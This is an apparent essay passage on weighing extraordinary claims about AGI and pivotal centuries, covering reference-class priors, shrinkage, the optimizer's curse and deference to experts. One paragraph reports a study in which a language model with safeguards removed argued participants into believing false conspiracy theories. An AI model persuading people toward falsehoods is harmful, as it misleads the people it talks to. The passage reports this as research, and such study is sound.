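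Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-year chance based on the history of technology. His preferred figure was about 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364, and the chance of success at some point in the following 16 years is

1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%.

Six decades of failure lower the yearly chance only slightly, because someone who started with a yearly chance of 1 in 300 would not have expected success by then. Davidson also counted attempts by effort instead of by years. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8% if each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as an attempt, and to 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run does. Combining these estimates and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1 to 18%) and 20% by 2100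 (5 to 35%).

Karnofsky's own figures for transformative AI were only slightly higher, and he concluded that the burden of proof on more detailed forecasts was not enormous.

Davidson notes that people often call AGI unrealistic because its impact would be so large, and he uses this objection to set one of his inputs, an upper limit on the first-year chance of AGI. If two past developments have transformed work and society on a comparable scale, and the chance of another depends on the pace of technological progress, the first-year chance should be below 1 in 130. This constrains the estimate, but only loosely, since a first-year chance of exactly 1 in 130 would still give a nearly 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson admits that there may be no past development as large as AGI, in which case this comparison provides little guidance.

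These estimates date from 2021, and some of their inputs are out of date. For computing power, Davidson averaged over two guesses about the most expensive training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of data up to July 2026, shows that the record is already in the hundreds of millions. With the hundredfold fall in computing prices that Davidson expected, his lower guess implies a run using about 2,200 times as much computing as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. Most of the growth in Davidson's cautious scenario for 2036 has therefore happened about a decade early. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

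In Davidson's method, this growth has two opposite effects. Each increase that has not produced AGI counts as another failure, which lowers the chance that each later attempt will succeed, but the later attempts also come sooner. The capabilities of AI systems, which he deliberately left out of his evidence, have changed more. Epoch AI's 2022 summary lists his overly high near-term probabilities as a weakness, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. That objection is much weaker now that the systems have improved.

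### Who chooses the reference class

The priors in this debate differ by a factor of 100,000 trillion, mostly because people have counted different things over different periods.

| Claim about us or our century | Prior |
| --- | --- |
| Among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion |
| Among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million |
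| Most important of ten million centuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Among the million most influential of 100 billion people in the next 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| Most important of 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most important of the next ten centuries | 1 in 10 |

These are different claims, so they can have different priors without contradiction. But for somebody deciding whether to give now or save, only the claims about the next 1,000 years or so matter, because it is hard to pass money on for longer than that. MacAskill accepts this, though he thinks even the restricted claim is unlikely. Its prior is 1 in 10 if we count centuries, which is hardly extraordinary, and much lower if we count people. However, a donor with money, education and an interest in these questions already knows that they are unusual among people alive today.

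The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a different prior, under which early people are more likely to be the most influential. MacAskill rejects it partly because its results depend heavily on the choice of reference class, but his own method has the same weakness, as the table shows. He also objects that Ord treats "most influential" differently from "funniest". But there is a reason to do so, since some of the events that matter most, such as a civilisation's first spread to other stars, can happen only once and are more likely to come early.

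MacAskill would rather treat our being early in history as evidence than build it into the prior. The two methods give the same answer if done properly. The danger is setting the prior as if we had no idea when we live, then asking whether the arguments about AI alone can overcome it. We do have evidence that we live early in history, and it has to be counted too.

No choice of reference class is neutral, because even a uniform prior requires someone to decide what to count and where to stop, but some choices are better than others. Davidson considers a critic who says that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2%, however promising the project looked at the start. But technology progressed far less in an ancient year than in a modern one, a fact that both sides can check. Davidson corrects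 for this by weighting the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, which raises the chance to between 1 and 7% with the same starting date.

A critic of Thorstad could cite the long-run record of economic growth, but that case is harder to settle this way. Karnofsky mentions a model that extends the record's acceleration to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but the last 200 years alone suggest that growth will stay at a few per cent a year. A sceptic will tend to choose the shorter record and an enthusiast the longer one. Davidson calls his own choices highly subjective and invites readers to enter their own numbers. He also published a range over several reference classes, which at least shows how much the answer depends on who chose the classes.

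### MacAskill's change of view

MacAskill's view has since changed considerably. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Asked about his old scepticism, he contrasted an "outside view", which makes it very unlikely that we live at a crucial moment, with an "inside view" based on how particular trends work. He had informally tracked how well each view did since writing the essay, and thought the inside view had done better on the early spread of COVID-19, the timing of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI.

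This is weaker than a scored record, as MacAskill partly admits when he says he wishes he had done it more formally. He judged from memory, and the successful predictions came largely from a community he belongs to. He also acknowledges that superforecasters, people with strong general forecasting records, did not share many of his views about AI.

His other reason is better because it fills the gap he found in 2020. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If progress depends on investment, the next five to ten years should bring an unusually large share of the progress towards AGI. This argument narrows the important period to a decade, whereas the arguments that we live early and during fast growth had narrowed it only to an era of thousands of years.

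In the interview, MacAskill changed how much weight he gave to the evidence, but he did not give up the self-sampling assumption or put a new number on our being among the million most influential people. His recent work is consistent with this change. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists pieces from January 2026 on a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion and on how an international project to build AGI should work. In 2020 he concluded that altruists should generally invest their resources for later generations to use, but he currently describes his work as figuring out what people should be doing "now" to prepare for rapid AI-driven change.

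## The view that very large estimates are usually mistakes

On this view, the enormous size of a conclusion is a reason to doubt the calculation behind it, and a person can have this doubt without deciding how many centuries or people to count. Every estimate contains some error, and when one is far larger than the rest, part of the reason is often that its errors happened to make it too high.

Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the argument in mathematical form in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He imagines someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If the guess counts as an expected value, this person should walk past the child. Karnofsky argues that a rough guess, even an unbiased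 one (as likely to be too low as too high), becomes an expected value only after someone has combined it with everything else they know about how much good $1,000 tends to do. He is not objecting to doing as much good as possible.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Karnofsky illustrates this with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The average rating on its list was 3.66 out of 5, and its formula in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at that score. Three reviews are weak evidence, so a beer with only three, all five stars, would get 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would get 4.70.

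Estimates of how much good a charity does don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses bell curves instead. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 stands for an average use of the money and about two-thirds of uses fall between −1 and 1. The estimate is x, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the prior and the estimate, with each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The weights are 1 and 1/s², so

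adjusted estimate = (1 × 0 + x/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = x / (1 + s²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage. If s is 1, the estimate is as reliable as the prior, and an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5. If s is 10, the same estimate shrinks to 10/101, or about 0.1, which is barely above average. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

So far, the adjustment does not penalize an estimate for being large. For a given s, doubling the estimate doubles the adjusted value.

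### When a larger claim deserves less

That changes if larger estimates also contain larger errors. In a follow-up essay, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky argues that this is true of back-of-the-envelope calculations. He thinks the chance that the charity is really no better than average is about the same however high such a calculation comes out. For that to hold, the error s has to grow in proportion to the estimate x. The chance is 16% if s = x, and about 2% if s = x/2.

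With s = x/2, the adjusted estimate is x/(1 + x²/4). It peaks at 1 when x is 2, then falls as x increases further.

| Claimed value x | Adjusted, if s = 1 | Adjusted, if s = x/2 | Adjusted, if s = x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

In the last two columns, a donor should expect less from a charity with a claimed value of 100 than from one with a claimed value of 2. The estimate of 100 is so rough that the donor can learn almost nothing from it.

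Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested x/2 or the square root of x instead. Using x/2 only moves the peak. If s = √x, there is no peak, because the adjusted value is x/(1 + x), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky replied that only a proportional error keeps the chance of a worthless charity constant. I think his argument is stronger for really rough guesses, since with a square-root error an estimate of 100 would leave practically no chance that the charity was average or worse. For a careful estimate, the adjusted value may never start to fall.

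More evidence also postpones the decline. Suppose several people independently estimate the same charity's value, and each gets x with an error of x. The combined error is x/2 with four estimates and x/10 with a hundred. A hundred estimates of 10 therefore give an adjusted value of 5, whereas a single estimate of 10 gives 0.1. But the estimates have to be independent, and Karnofsky warns that formal estimates of the same charity usually share data, assumptions and simplifications.

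Karnofsky's argument lowers the estimated value of an action, not the probability of a statement. Some readers thought he meant that people who are unsure of a probability should treat it as extremely small. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) rejects that approach as highly flawed. His argument therefore gives little direct reason to doubt that AI will transform this century, but it does give a reason to discount a rough calculation of how many lives a donation would save by making that transformation go better.

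### The optimizer's curse

People usually rank several options and pay most attention to the one with the highest estimate, which makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that whoever picks that option should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

In one of their examples, which the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the winner looks good purely because of luck. The effect weakens when the options really differ. If their true values are one unit apart, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. If they are three units apart, the average excess is only 0.07. (These figures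 come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, since a simulation error had made the original paper's figures too low.)

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The builder who bids lowest for a contract has probably underestimated the costs. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision, even though the estimate is too optimistic.

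Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a bad decision when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with errors of 200. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. A donor who chose the grounded charity with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

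Shrinkage corrects this. The shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + (50/100)²), or 0.8, for the grounded charities and 1/(1 + (200/100)²), or 0.2, for the speculative ones. With these factors, the simulated donor picked a grounded charity 90% of the time and did better than with any other strategy.

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the spread of the true effects or the spread of the errors. Errors may also share a source, which weakens the curse, because a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't change their order. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly for these reasons. It does discount particular results it distrusts. For deworming programmes, whose main estimated benefit rests on follow-ups to a single experiment, GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13.

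Arguments about the future go through a similar selection if people mostly repeat the dramatic ones. How exaggerated these arguments are depends on how noisy such calculations are compared with the real differences between possible futures, and there is very little data on that comparison.

### Large effects in medicine

Medicine has better data, because large trials often follow small ones. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* compares small and large trials of the same treatments. The small trials gave more extreme results in nearly three-quarters of the comparisons. Their odds ratios, where lower meant the treatment did better, were on average about 15% lower than those of the large trials. For small trials published before the first large one, the gap was about 19%.

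Noise would make as many small trials too pessimistic as too optimistic, so something else must also have skewed the published results, such as selective publication or flaws in the trials. The study found a higher risk of bias in the small trials, particularly from missing data and from how researchers measured outcomes. Shrinkage corrects only for random error, so when there is also bias, the right discount is larger than the formula gives.

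Some researchers apply this kind of doubt to their own results. *Ultrasound‐Guided Stellate Ganglion Block in Fibromyalgia* reports a trial of an injection near a cluster of nerves in the neck to treat chronic pain. The benefit was more than 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for the usual drug, 0.4 to 0.8 for exercise, and rarely more than 1 for most other pain procedures. The researchers concluded that the true effect was probably smaller. The injection can make an eyelid droop, and they suggested that patients may have worked out from this that they had received the real treatment, then reported less pain because they expected to feel better.

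That is a good example of using size as a warning. The researchers knew what similar treatments achieve, noticed that their result was out of line, and looked for a specific fault rather than concluding that the treatment was useless. The claim that this century will decide the whole future has no comparable list of past results, so it is harder to say what would count as out of line.

### "Fishy" conclusions

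In 2020, MacAskill argued against the idea that we live at the hinge of history, both because its prior was low and because the idea was "fishy". MacAskill explained the difference with a pack of cards. A shuffled pack can come out in about 10⁶⁸ orders, all equally unlikely. If somebody deals a jumbled sequence, we have no reason to doubt that they shuffled, even though that exact sequence was extremely unlikely. If they deal the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on through the pack, they almost certainly didn't shuffle.

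The perfect sequence is suspicious because another explanation makes it likely. Suppose the dealer had a one in a million chance of forgetting to shuffle, and an unshuffled pack always comes out in perfect order. Forgetting and then dealing that sequence has a probability of 10⁻⁶, whereas shuffling and then dealing it has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. The odds that the dealer forgot are therefore about 10⁶² to 1.

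MacAskill applies the same comparison to people who seem to find themselves at the decisive moment in history. He thinks that

P(poor reasoning) × P(seems decisive, given poor reasoning)

is much greater than

P(good reasoning) × P(seems decisive, given good reasoning).

He gives two reasons to expect mistakes in this direction. The first is that current events are more vivid than those of the distant past or future, so they seem more important. His example is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The example is awkward because Qin did go on to unify China in 221 BC, so Li Si was right that the moment was unusual, even if he was wrong about the 10,000 ages. The second reason is that people like himself, who want the world to do more about extinction risk, may look mainly for arguments that support doing more.

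The comparison depends on numbers that MacAskill doesn't supply. Suppose half the people who think about the question reason poorly, and 2% of them conclude that their own century is decisive, while the other half reason well and always get the answer right. If one century in 1,000 is decisive, poor reasoners conclude that theirs is decisive 20 times as often as good reasoners do, so someone who concludes this has about a 5% chance of having reasoned well. If one century in ten is decisive, the chance is about 83%.

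The fishiness of a conclusion therefore depends on how often mistakes would produce it, as with the self-interested lottery witness, and is not a separate objection to add to a low prior. The deck of cards makes this seem easier to judge than it is, because everyone knows the order of an unshuffled pack, whereas poor reasoning about history can lead to almost any conclusion, including that little will change.

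### The reply: how thin are the tails?

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013), the most detailed reply to Karnofsky, defends charities that try to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Kaas wrote it with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI and had an obvious interest in the answer.

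Kaas begins with an example in Karnofsky's favour. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets". The probability is 4,999 in 10,000 that they're impossible and a donation does nothing, 5,000 in 10,000 that they're mildly useful and it does 1 unit of good, and 1 in 10,000 that they cure lung cancer and it does 100 units. The mild use contributes 0.5 to the expected value, and the cure contributes 0.01.

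An analyst then reports that the value is 100. The analyst finds the right answer half the time and otherwise guesses at random among the three possible answers. The report has a probability of 2/3 if the value is 100 and 1/6 if it isn't, which gives a Bayes factor of 4. This raises the cure's contribution to about 0.04, and the expected value of the donation from 0.51 to only 0.54.

So a favourable report makes almost no difference, but only because the cure started out so unlikely and the analyst was so unreliable. If the cure had started at a probability of 1 in 100, the same report would have raised the cure's contribution from 1 to about 4, and the cure would have dominated the decision. Kaas argues that Karnofsky's conclusions also depend on the prior he chose.

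One problem is that the estimate may already include a prior. If the analyst has allowed for the fact that most charities achieve little, a donor who shrinks the figure again counts that fact twice. The same mistake on BeerAdvocate would be to take the 3.97 that the formula gives a beer with three perfect reviews, treat it as the raw average and apply the formula again. The beer would drop to 3.73, almost the same score as a beer with no reviews. Kaas thinks double counting is a real risk but a smaller issue than the prior itself.

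A normal distribution has very thin tails, so extreme values are very improbable. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability density at 10 is e⁻⁵⁰ times the density at 0, or about 2 in 10²². Someone with this prior has almost ruled out a value of 10 before seeing any evidence. This is why the example in which an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 is odd. If the prior and the error size were both right, an estimate as high as 10 would occur less than once in a trillion attempts. Anyone who got one should suspect that the prior or the error size was wrong, rather than settle on 5, which is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the estimate.

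The philanthropy researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on Karnofsky's follow-up, pointed out that charities differ enormously. Vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity more than seven standard deviations above the mean should occur only once in hundreds of billions of cases. A person with that prior couldn't believe, even in hindsight, that vaccinating people against smallpox did far more good than an ordinary donation.

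Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior about the number of lives saved, and suggested a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, a charity 1,000 times better than the typical one is three standard deviations out, which happens about once in 740 cases. A charity a billion times better is nine standard deviations out, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁹.

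Kaas also tries a power law, whose tail is heavier. In his example, the probability that a million dollars saves at least X lives is (10/X)^1.5. That gives 1 in 1,000 for saving 1,000 lives and 1 in a million for saving 100,000. The second outcome is 100 times as good and 1,000 times as unlikely, so evidence ten times as strong would make up the difference. That standard is demanding but achievable, whereas under the normal prior practically no evidence would be enough.

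Asteroid tracking shows that such evidence can exist. Kaas estimates that about $100 million spent on surveys ruled out an imminent extinction-level impact, which had roughly a one in a million chance per century. Counting only people alive at the time, that is about one expected life saved per $10,000, worse than the $1,000 per life he assumes for good international aid. If future generations count too, the value is vastly higher. Shulman used this in a reductio he called the "charity doomsday argument". Someone whose prior rules out immensely valuable charities would have to conclude that humanity has no long future, because tracking asteroids would have been immensely valuable if it did. But a belief about charities shouldn't be enough to predict that.

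This part of the reply succeeds against the thin-tailed prior but does less for the charities Kaas most wanted to defend. He cites a talk in which Anna Salamon estimated that research on AI risk saved eight expected lives per dollar. He argues that, even counting only people now alive, international aid would do better only if that estimate had at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. But Salamon's estimate multiplied several guesses together, whereas astronomers could count asteroids and calculate their orbits. Karnofsky's 2014 version of the argument allows for heavy tails and reaches a similar result for estimates like Salamon's. An estimate vague enough to be compatible with almost any value hardly moves the prior, whatever shape the prior has.

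### When the reassuring argument is flawed

Mistakes also occur in arguments that a catastrophe will *not* happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

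Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The first term, which covers a sound argument, is about 10⁻⁹. The second, which covers a flawed one, is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the world population used in the calculation, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

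Making the calculated risk even smaller would hardly lower the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same two chances of 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would still be one in a million.

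A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

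Safety reports can contain such mistakes too. Before physicists started an earlier collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, an influential analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected figure was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

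A flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that there is danger. The least certain number in the calculation is the risk of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. They use 1 in 1,000 as an illustration, but a physicist who saw no plausible way for a collider to destroy the Earth might choose a far smaller number. Ord and colleagues suggest making progress by finding further arguments that don't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk of disaster in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the possibility that both arguments are flawed adds only 1 in a billion to the total risk.

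They also apply the point to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they're wrong and people should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they're right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

The formula implies that doubt about an argument moves a person's credence towards what they would believe if the argument failed. Doubt therefore lowers credence in an enormous outcome if the argument gives it a higher probability than that, and raises credence if the argument gives it a lower one. In this table, the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the person would give the outcome a 1% chance if the argument were flawed.

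| Probability if the argument is sound | Credence after allowing for a flaw |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% |

The same doubt lowers the alarming figure by less than a third but multiplies the reassuring one by about 3,000. A person would have to be about 99% sure that the argument was flawed to bring the 90% down to 2% in this way. That may be reasonable for an argument with many shaky steps, but "you could be wrong" is not enough to justify it. The result also depends on starting from 1%. Someone who started from one of the tiny hinge-of-history priors would return to almost zero if the argument failed, although the 90% would still fall only to 63%.

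Ord and Karnofsky disagreed about this method in the comments on the 2011 essay. Karnofsky objected that allowing a fixed chance of error, such as 90%, is the kind of correction he was arguing against, because it doesn't depend on how far the estimate is from the prior. Ord answered that the method is perfectly Bayesian but doesn't assume a normal or log-normal prior, and he thought those priors were wrong for such cases. The disagreement matters most for the largest claims. If the chance of a flaw stays at 90% however much is at stake, the expected value of acting on the argument keeps growing with the size of its conclusion. It stops growing only if the chance that the argument is sound falls at least as fast as the stakes rise.

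## The view that most people should not let arguments move them

The more often arguments of a given kind are flawed, the more a listener should discount each one, and many listeners can't tell flawed arguments from sound ones. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander concludes that these listeners should often refuse to let arguments change their minds at all. A friend had complained to him that many people lack the basic skill of accepting a conclusion after hearing a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed, but decided a few hours later that the skill would harm most people.

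When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the chronology of the ancient world. It seemed so obviously correct that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He kept changing his mind in this way for several more rounds.

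Alexander escaped by reading other crackpots. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. The probabilities of four incompatible theories can't add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 25%, however compelling each theory seems by itself. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying it, so he accepts what professors of archaeology think. If somebody brings him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but still believe the historians.

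### How often false arguments convince

Alexander calls this "the correct Bayesian action". If a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence, and he should keep his prior. That is correct for the case he describes, but most listeners can tell true from false at least slightly better than chance. For them, the Bayes factor is

P(the argument convinces this listener | the claim is true) / P(the argument convinces this listener | the claim is false).

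Suppose a listener hears arguments for 1,000 claims, each with a 1% prior probability of being true, so about ten are true. If the arguments convince the listener of 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, the listener accepts 9 true claims and 594 false ones, and each accepted claim has about a 1.5% chance of being true. If the arguments convince the listener of only 10% of the false claims, the listener accepts 99 false ones, and the chance rises to about 8.3%.

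| How often true claims convince | How often false claims convince | Credence if convinced | Credence if not convinced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% | 0.10% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.7% | 3.9% |

A listener with rates of 90% and 60% would need twelve independent arguments to move from 1% to above 50%, while one with rates of 90% and 10% would need three. The more gullible listener can still learn from an argument that fails to convince them, because it lowers their credence to about a quarter of what it was. The bottom row describes someone who is more easily convinced by false arguments than by true ones, perhaps because liars can say whatever sounds best. That person should become more doubtful when an argument convinces them.

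Alexander goes further than his own reasoning allows when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the arguer is right. Useless evidence leaves a prior of 1% at 1%, not zero, and for an enormous conclusion that difference can matter a great deal.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a similar view with the same mathematics in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He considers arguments that are "apparently flawless", meaning that a person has spent time on them, finds each step compelling and can't find a mistake. Someone with no training in statistics should expect even a misleading statistical argument to look flawless, so that appearance is little evidence that the argument is sound. In the table's terms, a person who starts out 99% sure that a claim is false would still be 98.5% sure after an argument for it convinced them, if such arguments convince them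 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. If the second rate were 10%, they would drop to about 92%. If knowledge requires a probability of, say, 95%, they could still know that the claim was false in the first case but not in the second. Fantl draws the odd conclusion that an amateur can sometimes keep knowledge that an expert would lose.

One objection is that the argument itself is evidence, in addition to the fact that it looks flawless. Fantl answers with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. An experimental subject solves a simple logic puzzle, then learns that they have taken a drug that makes 80% of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong. The subject is immune, and the facts of the puzzle entail their answer. But they don't know they are immune, so they should give the answer only about a 20% chance of being right. The information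 about the drug is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. Fantl thinks a lack of training can have much the same effect as the drug.

The same doubt could apply to the listener's reasons for rejecting the claim. Fantl's amateur keeps their knowledge only if it rests on something they are competent to judge. That condition is easy to meet for somebody who hears a clever proof that nothing moves. It is much harder to meet for somebody who rejects a forecast about AI because rapid growth usually levels off, since that is an economic argument they may be no better at judging than the forecast. Fantl also warns that people find flaws in sound arguments against their own views, so an apparent mistake is often weak evidence against an argument.

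### Measuring gullibility

Experiments give some idea of how well ordinary people judge arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Average belief began at about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could easily have been due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories slightly stronger than those against, at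 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84.

Very large changes of mind were a better guide. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. If we treat these as the two rates, the Bayes factor is about 2.3, which would raise a 1% prior to about 2.3%. The estimate is rough because the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the participants had chosen theories they already found half-plausible.

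Two other results count against refusing to listen. After the conversations in favour of a theory, a second model rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Hearing the other side therefore helped, although the participants also learned that the first model had misled them, and nobody replied to the rebuttal, whereas Velikovsky's defenders had replied to his critics. In another experiment, when the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11 when arguing against them. How often false arguments convince someone thus depends partly on whether anything stops the arguer from making things up, which listeners can sometimes judge even when they can't judge the argument itself.

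### Deferring to experts

Alexander uses terrorists to illustrate the risks of believing arguments. He had heard of a study that found militant Islamists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers. He suggests that a clever engineer may never have been misled by an argument too sophisticated for them to evaluate, so when Osama bin Laden offers a good argument for terrorism, the engineer accepts it. This is a guess, and Alexander mentions a competing explanation, that engineering teaches people to see the world in black and white.

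His example of doctors is better. Someone complained to him that doctors ignore the latest studies, then almost immediately that 50 to 90% of medical studies are wrong. If that many are wrong, a doctor who believed every new study would usually be misled. Doctors wait for repeated studies and meta-analyses, and rely on organisations that sift the results. They do change their minds, but leave much of the judging to people who are better at it.

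The philosopher Michael Huemer (2005) turned this into a general argument in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* An ordinary person who wants the truth about a public controversy can adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgement, or weigh the evidence themselves. Teachers usually recommend weighing the evidence. Huemer compares doing so to using a measuring device that is right 60% of the time when one that is right 80% of the time is available.

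If the experts agree, someone who studies the evidence and reaches the same view is no better off than if they had deferred to the experts. Someone who reaches a different view is probably wrong, because the experts are intelligent, know more and have spent longer on the question. If the experts disagree, their methods evidently don't settle the matter reliably, and an amateur using the same methods is unlikely to do better. Huemer recommends suspending judgement in that case.

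He also asks philosophy teachers what they would do if an undergraduate who had passed a critical thinking course told them a conclusion he had reached about the nature of ethics. Few would adopt the student's view on that basis. But if the student's methods aren't reliable enough to convince the teacher, it is hard to see why they should convince the student.

A natural compromise is to use both devices. On a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, if the two devices err independently, agreement between them raises the probability that the stronger one is right from 80% to 86%, and disagreement lowers it to 73%. The weaker device affects how confident to be but never reverses the answer. If five independent experts agree and the weaker device disagrees with them, the probability that they are right falls only from 99.90% to 99.85%. Huemer thinks the possible gain is too small to justify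 the risk, since people tend to give their own impressions too much weight.

In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya (2013) objects that finding the relevant experts and working out what most of them believe already takes critical thinking. He adds that a novice can sometimes offer a counterexample that a seasoned theorist has missed, and that public debate aims for people to accept conclusions for reasons, not only to hold true beliefs. For enormous conclusions, the most serious of these objections is the difficulty of finding experts. Experts on the Bronze Age are fairly easy to identify, but the claim that this century will decide the whole future draws on computer science, economics, history and philosophy, and no established profession is responsible for judging it.

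Huemer's advice to suspend judgement doesn't specify what credence to have. If half the experts on a disaster put its chance at 20% and the other half put it at 0.1%, a listener who trusts both groups equally should put it at about 10%. A listener who takes suspending judgement as a reason to ignore the disaster has in effect sided with the sceptics. Where there are no experts, Alexander's advice to keep one's prior is no easier to follow. Writers have proposed priors for our living at a decisive time that range from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million trillion, and choosing among them means evaluating the kind of argument that the listener is supposed to be bad at evaluating.

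### Who has engaged with the arguments

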